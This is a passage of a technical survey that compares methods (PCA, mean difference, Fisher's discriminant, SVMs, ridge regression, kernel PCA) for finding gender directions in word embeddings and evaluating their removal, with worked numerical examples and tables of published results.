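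In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) measured how much bias each component carries. They ran PCA on the differences between the words in gender pairs. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. They then removed the components from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors, one at a time and cumulatively. Direct bias, the average size of a neutral word's projection onto the gender direction, fell almost to zero once the first component was removed. Removing later components barely changed direct bias but kept distorting the vectors, and words lost more of their original neighbours.

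The sharp drop in direct bias is weak evidence for a single gender direction, because it follows partly from how direct bias is measured. If the gender direction is the first component, removing that component makes every projection onto it exactly zero, however many dimensions gender has.

WEAT behaved differently. Its score rose and fell as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, and no single component had a large effect. For vectors of length one, WEAT's numerator is p·q, where p is the gap between the averages of the two target sets and q is the gap between those of the two attribute sets. Removing a component u changes it to

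p·q − (p·u)(u·q)

if we ignore the small changes in the words' lengths. The product (p·u)(u·q) can be positive or negative, so removing a component can lower the score or raise it. Kresin and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias is spread over many dimensions. That is true of what WEAT measures, but the gaps p and q include every difference between the word sets, whether or not it has anything to do with gender. Male and female names can differ in typical age, for example, and career and family words differ in topic.

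*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) gives more direct support for several gender dimensions. "A person prepared a meal" implies neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal". A model using GloVe gave a 93% probability that the sentence with "he" followed, but only 24% for the one with "she". Dawkins measured this error for 16 embeddings, most of them edited to reduce bias, and looked for a property of the vectors that predicted it. Direct bias had a correlation of only 0.104 with the error, compared with 0.667 for a measure that combined four gender components, weighted by their shares of the variance.

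There are reasons to doubt that all four components represent gender. Dawkins obtained them from every possible difference between 100 female names and 100 male names. If f is a female name and m a male one, the average over all 10,000 pairs is

mean of (f − m)(f − m)ᵀ = Σ_f + Σ_m + ddᵀ

where d is the gap between the two group averages, and Σ_f and Σ_m are the covariance matrices of the female and male names. Only ddᵀ comes from the gap between the genders. The other terms describe how names of the same gender differ, and Swinger and colleagues found that names cluster by age and ethnicity as well as gender. Dawkins also chose four components because that number gave the best correlation, which is risky with 16 data points. And the advantage over direct bias could come from using names instead of pairs such as she–he.

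Still, the components were useful. Partly removing them from GN-GloVe vectors, in proportion to their weights, reduced the error from 0.149 to 0.111. Removing them completely, which treats them all as pure gender, left the error almost unchanged at 0.150.

### Two components in ELMo

Gender can also take up more than one dimension when a word's vector depends on its context. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, took 400 sentences with at least one gendered word and made a copy of each with the gender swapped. An occupation word such as "secretary" then has one ELMo vector in the sentence with "she" and another in the sentence with "he". They subtracted one vector from the other and ran PCA on the differences. Two components stood out, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had found one in a static embedding.

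Zhao and colleagues plotted occupation words from a few other sentences. The first component separated male contexts from female ones, and the second placed "lawyer" and "developer" on one side and "cashier" and "nurse" on the other. They interpret the first component as the gender of the context and the second as the gender associated with the occupation.

The second component is surprising because both vectors in a difference belong to the same occupation word, so any fixed stereotype attached to that word should cancel. The stereotype can affect the differences only if changing "he" to "she" moves the vector for "nurse" differently from the vector for "lawyer". If this happens in ELMo, the effects of context and stereotype do not simply add up, and no single direction describes the change for every occupation. But this interpretation is based on a plot of selected words, so it is only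 suggestive.

An and colleagues found a single dominant component in newer language models, but this does not contradict the ELMo result from Zhao and colleagues. An and colleagues averaged each gendered word over thousands of sentences, which removes most of the effect of context, while Zhao and colleagues compared occupation words and kept the context.

### The reply from kernel PCA

The encoding of gender could still be linear even if it takes up several directions, since several directions span a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested linearity in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* by replacing the PCA in Bolukbasi and colleagues' method with kernel PCA.

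Kernel PCA maps each vector w to a longer vector Φ(w) and looks for principal components there. For a vector (a, b), one such map is

Φ(a, b) = (a², √2·ab, b²)

In the example with female words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and male words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the middle coordinate of Φ is positive for the female words and negative for the male ones, so gender is now a straight direction, which it was not in the original plane. In other cases the longer vectors can have a huge or even infinite number of coordinates, but PCA needs only their dot products, which can be computed with a simple formula called a kernel. In this example the kernel is κ(w, z) = Φ(w)·Φ(z) = (w·z)².

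Vargas and Cotterell found gender components in this larger space from the usual pairs and removed them from all words by correcting the dot products:

corrected κ(w, z) = κ(w, z) − Σ_k β_k(w) β_k(z)

where β_k(w) is the position of w on component k. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, this is the same as removal by projection. They compared it with several nonlinear kernels: the radial basis function (RBF), which depends on the distance between two words, the sigmoid, the Laplace, polynomials up to the fourth degree, and mixtures of these. If gender were encoded in a curved way that these kernels could capture, the nonlinear versions should remove more of it.

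They did not. These are some of the results, including Gonen and Goldberg's SVM test and their correlation between an occupation's original bias and its number of male neighbours:

| Test and embedding | Original | Linear | RBF | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family, word2vec | 1.622 | 1.327 | 1.321 | 1.311 |
| WEAT, career and family, GloVe | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.443 |
| SVM accuracy, word2vec | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
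| SVM accuracy, GloVe | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 91.4% |
| Neighbour correlation, word2vec | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.708 |
| Neighbour correlation, GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.715 |

The RBF kernel's results are nearly the same as the linear ones, and the Laplace kernel's are often worse. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity barely changed with any of the methods. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias, but note that other nonlinear methods might give different results.

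The close match between the linear and RBF columns may be weaker evidence for the linear view than it appears. The RBF kernel is exp(−γ‖w − z‖²), which equals exp(−2γ)·exp(2γ w·z) for vectors of length one. When γ is small, the second factor is approximately 1 + 2γ w·z, so the kernel is almost linear in the dot product and kernel PCA will find almost the same components as ordinary PCA. Vargas and Cotterell used default settings after finding that other values made little difference. The Laplace kernel is a better test of a different geometry, and its poor results favour the linear view.

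The linear edit still left an SVM with 70% accuracy on word2vec, compared with 50% for guessing, and none of the nonlinear kernels in the table did better. Gonen and Goldberg had found 89% in a similar test of edited word2vec vectors, so the figure depends on the edit and the classifier. In both cases, associations among neutral words explain the leftover accuracy more easily than a curve in the gender subspace that linear PCA had missed.

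## Why the same words give different directions

Rathore and colleagues illustrate all four of their methods with the same six words: "man", "woman", "brother", "sister", "he" and "she". Because the words are the same, any difference between the directions must come from the formulas. The formulas all use the gap between the averages of the two groups and the way words vary within each group, but they combine these two quantities differently.

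### Eight words and four formulas

Suppose that the two groups are equal in size. Let Δ = f̄ − m̄ be the gap between their averages, and let W be the within-group covariance matrix, which we assume is the same for both groups. Here is an example with four words in each group:

| | Royal, adult | Royal, young | Common, adult | Common, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | queen (6, 4) | princess (6, 2) | woman (0, 4) | girl (0, 2) |
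| Male | king (3, 1) | prince (3, −1) | man (−3, 1) | boy (−3, −1) |

Changing any word from male to female adds (3, 3), so Δ = (3, 3). Rank moves a word by 6 along the first coordinate and age moves it by 2 along the second. Within each group, the first coordinate therefore has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is zero, so W = diag(9, 1).

The mean difference points along Δ, at 45 degrees to the first axis.

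In this notation, Fisher's discriminant maximises (w·Δ)² / (wᵀWw). Setting the derivative to zero gives Ww ∝ Δ, where ∝ means "points the same way as", and therefore

w ∝ W⁻¹Δ

W⁻¹, the inverse of W, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by W. When W is diagonal, multiplying by W⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its variance. The result is (3/9, 3/1) = (0.33, 3), which lies at 84 degrees.

Pooled PCA ignores the labels and uses the covariance matrix S of all eight words. A word's deviation from the overall mean has two parts: its deviation from its group's average, and the group's own deviation, which is +Δ/2 or −Δ/2. The cross-products of the two parts cancel because deviations within a group average to zero. That leaves

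S = W + ¼ΔΔᵀ

Here S has variances of 11.25 and 3.25 and a covariance of 2.25. Its largest eigenvalue is 11.84, and the eigenvector lies at 15 degrees.

Paired PCA uses the difference vectors d_i = f_i − m_i. Their average is Δ. If C is their covariance matrix, the average of d_i d_iᵀ, without centring, is

ΔΔᵀ + C

With the natural pairs, such as queen–king and girl–boy, every difference is (3, 3), so C is zero and the first component is exactly Δ. At the other extreme, the partners vary independently, as they would on average if we paired the words at random. Subtracting independent quantities adds their variances, so C = 2W. The matrix has variances of 27 and 11 and a covariance of 9, and its first component lies at 24 degrees.

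To compare the directions, we can measure the gap between the groups along each one and the variance that remains within the groups. We can also put a boundary halfway between the two averages and count how many of the eight words fall on the correct side:

| Method | Direction | Angle | Gap | Variance within groups | Words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled PCA | (0.97, 0.25) | 15° | 3.66 | 8.49 | 4 |
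| Paired PCA, independent partners | (0.91, 0.41) | 24° | 3.97 | 7.66 | 4 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | 4.24 | 5.00 | 6 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (0.11, 0.99) | 84° | 3.31 | 1.10 | 8 |

The mean difference has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with pooled PCA, 0.78 with Fisher's discriminant, and 0.93 with paired PCA with independent partners. Pooled PCA and Fisher's discriminant have a similarity of only 0.36 with each other.

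Pooled PCA separates the four royal words from the four common words, so its direction represents rank. The mean difference gives the widest gap, but rank still affects its scores, so "king" and "woman" get the same score, as do "prince" and "girl". Fisher's discriminant gives a narrower gap because it avoids the variation in rank, and it classifies every word correctly.

The formula for S assumes groups of equal size. If a share π of the words is female, the factor ¼ becomes π(1 − π). With nine male words for every female word, the factor is 0.09 and the pooled PCA direction falls to 6 degrees. An unbalanced list doesn't affect the methods that use labels in this way, because the directions of Δ and W⁻¹Δ don't depend on π.

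### When the methods agree

All four methods agree when words vary equally in every direction within the groups. W is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so dividing by it doesn't change any direction. The gap between the groups also makes Δ the direction of greatest variance.

The mean difference and Fisher's discriminant also agree under a weaker condition, that Δ is an eigenvector of W. Within each group, a word's position along Δ is then uncorrelated with its position in any direction perpendicular to Δ, so the classifier has no correlated variation to cancel.

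Pooled PCA may still differ from both the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant. If changing a word from male to female added (0, 3) instead of (3, 3), those two methods would both point along the second axis. The pooled variance along that axis would be 1 + 9/4 = 3.25, against 9 along the first, so pooled PCA would return the first axis, at right angles to the gap. It would switch to the second axis only if the gap exceeded about 5.7. Near that gap size, a small change in the seed words could turn the direction by 90 degrees.

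A wide gap makes PCA more reliable, because ¼ΔΔᵀ grows with the square of the gap while W stays the same. With Δ = (30, 30), pooled PCA lies at 44.5 degrees. Fisher's discriminant stays at 84 degrees however wide the gap is, because scaling Δ doesn't change the direction of W⁻¹Δ. A support vector machine's direction does change, from 90 degrees in the original example to 49, for geometric reasons explained below. So two classifiers can differ from each other as much as either differs from an average.

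### One step or one line

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) starts from the same ideal case as the natural pairs above, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The paper studies language-model activations, but the same algebra applies to word embeddings. The mean difference recovers the vector exactly, while the first principal component of all the points together can be nearly at right angles to it.

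They also say that PCA of the differences is undefined in this case, because identical differences have no variance. That is true only if we subtract their mean, which is the centring error again. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes avoiding the problem by reversing the sign of each difference at random before PCA. This leaves the products d_i d_iᵀ unchanged but moves the average difference close to zero, so centring does little harm.

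For pairs that are not ideal, Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best single step. Suppose we add one fixed vector v to every male word and want to land as close as possible to its female partner. The average squared error is

mean of ‖d_i − v‖² = ‖Δ − v‖² + (total variance of the d_i)

The second term doesn't depend on v, so the best choice is v = Δ. This is a good argument for using the mean difference to move words from one group to the other. It doesn't show which direction best detects gender, and it applies to a vector whose length is fixed as well as its direction.

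Paired PCA solves a looser problem, minimising the average of ‖d_i − t_i v‖² with a separate multiplier t_i for each pair. All pairs share the line along v, but their fitted differences t_i v can vary in length and even point in opposite directions. This suits a concept whose strength varies from pair to pair, but variation unrelated to the concept can determine the line if it is large enough.

The size of C depends on how the words are paired. If partners' deviations from their group averages have correlation ρ, then C = 2(1 − ρ)W. In the example, the paired PCA direction moves from 24 degrees at ρ = 0 to 33 at ρ = 0.5, 42 at ρ = 0.9 and 45 at ρ = 1. Even when partners are independent, pairing gives a better direction than pooling, because 2W + ΔΔᵀ is twice W + ½ΔΔᵀ, so the gap Δ has twice the weight relative to W that it has in S. This may be why Dev and Phillips still saw one dominant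 component after pairing names at random.

Systematic mismatches can shift the first component more. Suppose we pair "queen" with "man", "woman" with "king", "princess" with "boy" and "girl" with "prince". The differences are (9, 3) and (−3, 3), twice each, and the first component lies at 13 degrees, even further from Δ than the pooled PCA direction. If we instead match ranks and cross ages, pairing "queen" with "prince" and so on, the first component lies at 51 degrees. The mean difference lies at 45 degrees in every case.

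### Where a concept is written and where it is best read

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* bases the distinction between pattern and filter on two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal appears in the data:

x = a·s + noise

Here s is the signal, such as a word's gender, and a is the pattern, the direction in which the data x change as the signal changes. A backward model estimates the signal as w·x, where the filter w is the direction that gives the best estimate.

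With gender coded as +½ and −½, the pattern is Δ. The filter has to both respond to the signal and suppress everything else, and the suppression turns it away from the pattern. In the eight-word example, both coordinates shift by 3 between male and female words, so the pattern gives them equal weight. But gender is much easier to read from the second coordinate, because age disturbs it by only 1, while rank disturbs the first by 3. Fisher's discriminant therefore gives the second coordinate nine times the weight of the first.

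A filter can give most of its weight to a coordinate that contains no signal. In one of the paper's examples, the two groups have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the averages differ only in the first coordinate. Within each group, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. W⁻¹Δ then gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

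We can convert a filter into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data. For Fisher's discriminant,

S W⁻¹Δ = (W + ¼ΔΔᵀ) W⁻¹Δ = (1 + ¼ΔᵀW⁻¹Δ) Δ

The factor in brackets is a single number, so the result points along Δ. In the example, the factor is 3.5, and multiplying (0.33, 3) by S gives (10.5, 10.5). This is also why a least-squares classifier, whose direction is S⁻¹Δ, has the same direction as Fisher's discriminant.

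Training one of these classifiers and converting its weights into a pattern therefore gives the same direction as subtracting one group's average from the other's. The two directions match only approximately if the classifier has a penalty or uses a different loss, such as the logistic regression loss.

A simulation in the same paper measured how much filters can differ from a known pattern. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 measurements on 64 channels, mixing a weak signal with a much stronger distractor and random noise. The weights of an unregularised linear classifier had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to at least 0.96. The simple covariance between each channel and the label, which is proportional to the mean difference when the two groups are equal in size, did about as well. These results were expected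 to be better because the data came from a forward model with a fixed pattern. The size of the difference is more informative, since 1,000 measurements are plenty for 64 channels.

Filters were also less stable than patterns from one dataset to the next, because they depend on the noise as well as the signal. In the eight-word example, exchanging the effects of rank and age, so that W = diag(1, 9), turns Fisher's discriminant from 84 degrees to 6. The mean difference stays the same, because a change from male to female still adds (3, 3). A new seed list with the same gap but a different mix of topics could also turn the discriminant.

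The mean difference also picks up any other attribute that is more common in one group than in the other. If our female seed words were "queen" and "princess" and our male ones "man" and "boy", the gap would be (9, 3), at 18 degrees, and would mostly represent rank. No formula could fix this using only these four words, because they don't show which part of the gap is due to gender. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* rules out this problem by assuming that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to find the direction.

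### A scale from classifier to principal component

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also places the three kinds of direction on a single scale, using a method called continuum regression that Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. The scale depends on two properties of a unit vector v. One is the variance of all the words along it, V(v) = vᵀSv. The other is its predictivity, the squared correlation between a word's position along v and its label. For two equal groups this is

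R²(v) = (v·Δ)² / (4V(v))

Continuum regression looks for the v that maximises

J_γ(v) = R²(v) · V(v)^γ

where γ sets how much variance counts. At γ = 0 only predictivity matters, and the answer is Fisher's discriminant. At γ = 1 the variance cancels and leaves (v·Δ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δ. As γ grows without limit, variance outweighs everything else and v approaches the first component of pooled PCA. These are the directions for the eight words:

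| γ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 84° | 64° | 45° | 32° | 22° | 15° |

The scale turns the choice among three seemingly unrelated methods into a choice of how much weight to give the variance of words along a direction. A classifier gives variance no weight, so it can produce a direction along which words differ only slightly, provided that they differ consistently. PCA gives variance so much weight that gender no longer affects the result. The mean difference gives predictivity and variance equal weight. Nothing in the mathematics makes equal weight correct, however, and a value such as 0.8 or 1.5 may suit some purposes better.

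Paired PCA corresponds to a value of γ when C is a multiple of W. With independent partners, that value is about 3.9 in the example, and it falls to 1 as the matching improves. Systematic mismatches can produce a direction that no value of γ gives, such as the one at 13 degrees.

### What regularisation does to the direction

A penalty on large weights also moves a classifier along this scale. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They measure each vector along the principal components of the data. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so the problem splits into a separate one for each component, and the weight on a component is

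weight = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of that coordinate with the label, variance is its own variance, and n is the number of examples.

Without a penalty, each component's weight is its covariance with the label divided by its variance, which gives relatively more weight to components that vary little. With a very large penalty, λ/n is much larger than the variances, so every denominator is nearly the same and the weights are proportional to the covariances. For two groups labelled +1 and −1, the covariances are the coordinates of Δ/2, so the weights point along the mean difference.

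For the eight words, the components have variances of 11.84 and 2.66, and their covariances with the label are 1.83 and 1.07. The unpenalised weights are 0.15 and 0.40, so the component with less variance dominates. When λ/n is 10, the weights are almost equal, at 0.084 and 0.085. When λ/n is very large, they have the same ratio as the covariances, about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the first component. These are the corresponding directions:

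| λ/n | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 84° | 79° | 67° | 60° | 47° | 45° |

One might expect a penalty that reduces the influence of low-variance components to end up at the top principal component. Emneby and colleagues point out that it doesn't, because a component with high variance and no covariance with the label gets no weight whatever the penalty. Ridge regression covers only the part of the scale between the classifier and the mean difference. The correspondence is exact. Setting the derivative of J_γ to zero for γ between 0 and 1 gives

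v ∝ (S + κI)⁻¹Δ, with κ = γV(v) / (1 − γ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the ridge direction with λ/n = κ. The direction at γ = 0.5, for example, is the ridge direction with a λ/n of 6.5.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the same family with W in place of S, which gives the same directions for the same added constant. They express the constant as a multiple of the average within-group variance per dimension, because the effect of a given constant depends on the scale of the vectors. That average was about 0.01 in the Llama model they studied and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so adding 1 would nearly erase the effect of W in Llama and change almost nothing in Gemma. For the eight words, the average is 5, and adding 5 gives a direction at 67 degrees. Anyone who reports a classifier direction should therefore also report the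 penalty and the scale of the vectors.

The weight formula also shows why unpenalised regression is fragile. Take a component that has nothing to do with gender. In a sample of n words, its covariance with the label will still differ from zero by chance, typically by σ_v σ_f /√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the label. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about

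σ_f / (σ_v √n)

which grows as σ_v shrinks. With 100 words and labels of +1 and −1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.1. One with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of about 10. Enough of these components can dominate the direction. Emneby and colleagues found suitable conditions for this in Llama-2-7B, where 3,976 of 4,096 components had a covariance with people's birth years within three standard errors of zero. A penalty keeps the denominator from falling below λ/n and so suppresses such components.

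Stopping training early has a similar effect to adding a penalty. Im and Li show that the first step of training a classifier from zero weights goes roughly in the direction of the mean difference. For logistic regression with two groups of equal size, the match is exact. The model starts by giving every word a probability of one half, so all words count equally in the first step, with opposite signs for female and male words. If training on the eight words continues without a penalty, the direction turns from 45 degrees towards the support vector machine's direction at 90 degrees. A researcher who stops after a few steps may be using a mean difference without knowing it.

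*On the interpretation of weight vectors* warns that regularisation may not make a filter match the pattern. A penalty builds in an assumption about the filter that may not hold for the pattern. For example, a filter that uses only a few coordinates can extract a signal that is present in many. In the simulation, penalising squared weights raised the correlation between filter and pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, still well below what conversion achieved. This is compatible with the result for very large penalties, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, that is, by how well the classifier worked on data left out of training. The penalty that predicts best is usually too weak to bring the filter to the mean difference.

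### Fewer seed words than dimensions

So far we have assumed that W has an inverse. With 20 seed words in 300 dimensions it doesn't, so Fisher's discriminant can't be computed. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as κ shrinks to zero, the direction of (W + κI)⁻¹Δ approaches that of the part of Δ perpendicular to every deviation within the groups.

Suppose the seed words are only "queen", "woman", "king" and "man". The gap is still (3, 3), but all four words are adult, so W = diag(9, 0). As κ shrinks, the direction approaches (0, 1). Both female words lie at 4 along it and both male words at 1. The fit looks perfect, but "princess" and "girl" lie at 2, closer to the male words. This happens because an unpenalised classifier treats every direction in which the seed words happen not to vary within each group as free of noise.

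A support vector machine handles this better because it never divides by W. The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) explains that if the hulls of the two groups don't overlap, finding the widest margin is the same as finding the closest points of the two hulls. The SVM direction runs along the line between those points.

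Every point in a hull is a weighted average of the words in the group, so we can write the SVM direction as

w ∝ Σ α_i f_i − Σ β_j m_j

where the weights α_i and β_j are never negative and each set adds up to 1. The mean difference has the same form with equal weights. The SVM is therefore also a difference of averages, but it chooses the weights that bring the two averages as close together as possible.

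For the eight words, the hulls are two rectangles. The lower edge of the female rectangle, between "girl" and "princess", is at height 2, and the upper edge of the male rectangle, between "man" and "king", is at height 1. The shortest line between them is vertical, so the SVM direction is at 90 degrees, and the four words not on these edges have no weight. When the gap is (30, 30), the rectangles no longer overlap horizontally, so the closest points are the corners "girl" and "king", and the line between them is at 49 degrees. As the gap widens, it matters less which points of the hulls we join, so the SVM direction approaches the mean difference, while Fisher's discriminant does not.

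In *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, Crisp and Burges extend this picture to SVMs that tolerate errors. Tolerating errors amounts to capping the weight of each word, which shrinks the hulls away from their extreme points. With four words in each group, the lowest possible cap is one quarter. At that cap, all the weights must be equal, so each hull shrinks to its group's average and the SVM direction becomes the mean difference. For the eight words, a cap of one half gives 72 degrees and a cap of one third gives 67 degrees.

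Lowering the cap doesn't always turn the SVM's direction steadily towards the mean difference. For the earlier list of "she", "woman" and "sister" against "he", "man" and "brother", the direction without a cap is 10 degrees from the mean difference. A cap of one half increases the angle to 14 degrees, and lower caps then reduce it to zero.

Whether unequal weights are an advantage depends on why the words differ. Suppose that each seed word is its group's typical vector plus a peculiarity of its own, and that these peculiarities all have length r and lie at right angles to one another and to the true gap Δ_0, as random vectors in 300 dimensions nearly do. The squared distance between two weighted averages is then

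‖Δ_0‖² + r² (Σ α_i² + Σ β_j²)

which is smallest when all the weights are equal. The SVM direction is therefore the mean difference. Here the gap between the sample averages is also at right angles to every deviation within the groups, so the ridge direction without a penalty agrees as well. So do pooled and paired PCA, because no direction within the groups has as much variance as the gap.

If the peculiarities differ in length, the SVM gives each word a weight proportional to 1/r_i². A word with several senses, such as "man", might have a peculiarity twice as long as the others and would get a quarter of their weight. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable word, whereas the mean difference weights every word in a group equally. The methods disagree more seriously when the seed words share a source of variation, such as rank in "queen", "princess", "king" and "prince". Parallel deviations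 don't average out as independent ones do, and each method treats them as part of the concept, as noise to cancel, or as something in between.

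## Whether the method or the choice of seed words matters more

Four methods can produce very different directions from the same seed words, at least in small examples built to show this. Directions can also differ because researchers choose different seed words, such as pronouns or first names. We could find out which matters more in real embeddings by changing one while holding the other fixed, but published comparisons do this only in part.

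### The same names, different methods

Rathore and colleagues made the most direct comparison of methods. Their seed words were men's and women's first names, such as "Jack" and "Susan". They computed a direction by each method, removed it once from the embedding, and measured the remaining bias with WEAT and two other tests. They left out paired PCA because names don't come in natural pairs.

The Embedding Coherence Test, which Dev and Phillips introduced, checks whether male and female words are close to the same occupations, in the same order. Take the average vector of some female words and rank a list of occupations by their cosine similarity to it. Then rank the same occupations by their similarity to the average of some male words. The score is the Spearman coefficient of the two rankings, which for n occupations without ties is

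1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of occupation i. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four occupations, if two neighbours swap places, the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A higher score means less bias.

The inference test is the one Dev and colleagues used for nationality, applied here to gender. They filled a sentence template with 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three gendered pairs such as man–woman to make over two million sentence pairs. One example is "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". The model should label such pairs neutral. With GloVe vectors, their model assigned a 50% probability that the first sentence implied the second. When they replaced "man" with "woman", it assigned a 65% probability to a contradiction.

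Dev and colleagues define two scores for this test. Net Neutral is the average probability of the neutral label, and Fraction Neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable label. Rathore and colleagues describe their score as a share but call it Net Neutral, so it is unclear which one they calculated. These are their results:

| Direction removed | Coherence test (higher is better) | WEAT (lower is better) | Inference test (higher is better) |
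|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 1.587 | 0.297 |
| Pooled PCA | 0.905 | 1.17 | 0.346 |
| Mean difference | 0.912 | 1.102 | 0.379 |
| Classifier, one round | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.383 |
| Iterative method | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.386 |

The last row shows a new method that Rathore and colleagues propose. Among the three older methods, the mean difference ranks first on the coherence test, with pooled PCA just behind it and the classifier last. On WEAT, the classifier ranks first and pooled PCA last. The order on the inference test is the same as on WEAT, but the classifier is only 0.004 ahead of the mean difference.

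Rathore and colleagues give no error bars, so we have to judge these gaps another way. When Dev and colleagues removed a random direction from GloVe, Net Neutral fell from 0.387 to 0.362 and Fraction Neutral rose from 0.394 to 0.405, averaged over eight such directions. Removing a direction unrelated to gender can therefore change the inference score by more than the 0.004 gap between the classifier and the mean difference. The 0.033 gap between pooled PCA and the mean difference is more likely to be real.

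The classifier's lead on WEAT is larger, but that may not be because it finds gender more accurately. As before, removing a direction u lowers WEAT's numerator by (p·u)(u·q). Here p is the gap between the female and male words, and q is the gap between two groups of stereotyped words. Rathore and colleagues used "strong", "intelligent", "brave" and "important" for one group and "pretty", "beautiful", "shy" and "homely" for the other. The classifier's low coherence score suggests that its direction overlaps less with p than the mean difference does. If so, it probably did better on WEAT by overlapping more with q, which also separates words about ability from words about looks.

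### A direction chosen to lower WEAT

The iterative method starts from the average m of the male names and the average f of the female names. It then adjusts these averages until removing the direction between them gives the lowest WEAT score it can find:

1. Keep f fixed and pick a male name x. Move m part of the way towards it, to (1 − α)m + αx, with α between 0 and 1.
2. Choose α by golden-section search, which repeatedly narrows the range that contains the lowest score. Each trial value of α requires removing the new direction and calculating WEAT again.
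3. Repeat this for every male name, starting each time from the latest m.
4. Keep m fixed and adjust f in the same way, using the female names.

Rathore and colleagues found that two rounds were enough. At every step, m and f are still weighted averages of names, as in a support vector machine, but the weights are chosen to lower WEAT.

Keeping to averages of names is important because a low WEAT score alone is not enough to show that the removed direction represents gender. The vector q is only the gap between two lists of stereotyped words. Removing its direction would reduce the WEAT numerator by exactly p·q, to zero, so it could give a perfect score without removing gender from anything else.

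Rathore and colleagues also explain why the seed words should differ from the test words. Suppose we compute the mean difference v from the same female and male words that the coherence test uses. After the removal, the gap between their averages is

f' − m' = (f − m) − (v·(f − m))v = 0

The two averages are now identical, so the two rankings of occupations match and the score is exactly 1, however much gender remains in the rest of the embedding. The researchers therefore used names as seed words and kept other gendered words for the tests. They also replaced the stereotyped words in the final WEAT with adjectives, so that the iterative method would not benefit from having been tuned on the same test.

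The separation between tuning and test data is probably incomplete. VERB's default WEAT lists contain gendered words and occupations, and the coherence test uses the same two kinds of word. If the researchers tuned the iterative method on those lists, its coherence score of 0.966 is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. On the inference test, which is the least similar to WEAT, the method scores only 0.003 higher than the classifier.

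### The same method, different words

With a single pair such as she–he, the method makes no difference, because the mean difference, paired PCA and a support vector machine all give the direction she − he. If we compare she − he with the direction that one of these methods finds from a longer list, we can therefore attribute any difference to the words alone, since the same method would have given she − he for the single pair.

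Dev and colleagues compared the direction she − he with two other gender directions in GloVe. Its cosine similarity with the mean difference of first names was 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees, so removing she − he would leave 60% of the length of the names direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction from a longer list of gendered pairs was 0.76, an angle of 41 degrees. The two nationality directions with a cosine similarity of 0.56 also came from one method, PCA, applied to different numbers of words.

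Dev and Phillips's direction from names has a cosine of 0.809 with their direction from gendered pairs. This result is harder to interpret because the two directions differ in method as well as seed words. They used the mean difference for one and paired PCA for the other.

The similarity between individual word pairs gives some idea of how much two seed lists will disagree. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson compared the difference vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs in the Google News vectors. The average cosine between two pairs' difference vectors was 0.5, compared with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.09 for randomly chosen words. Gender pairs therefore agree far more than chance, but two of them are typically 60 degrees apart.

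Averaging over more pairs reduces this disagreement. Suppose that all the difference vectors have length one and that any two of them have cosine ρ. The average of n difference vectors then has squared length (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the averages of two separate lists of n pairs have the cosine

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the cosine between the two lists' averages is 0.5 for one pair in each list, 0.75 for three pairs and 0.91 for ten. The cosine between one pair and the average of ten pairs that include it is √((1 + 9ρ)/10), or 0.74, close to the 0.76 that Dev and colleagues found in a different embedding. Ordinary variation between pairs can therefore explain a disagreement of that size.

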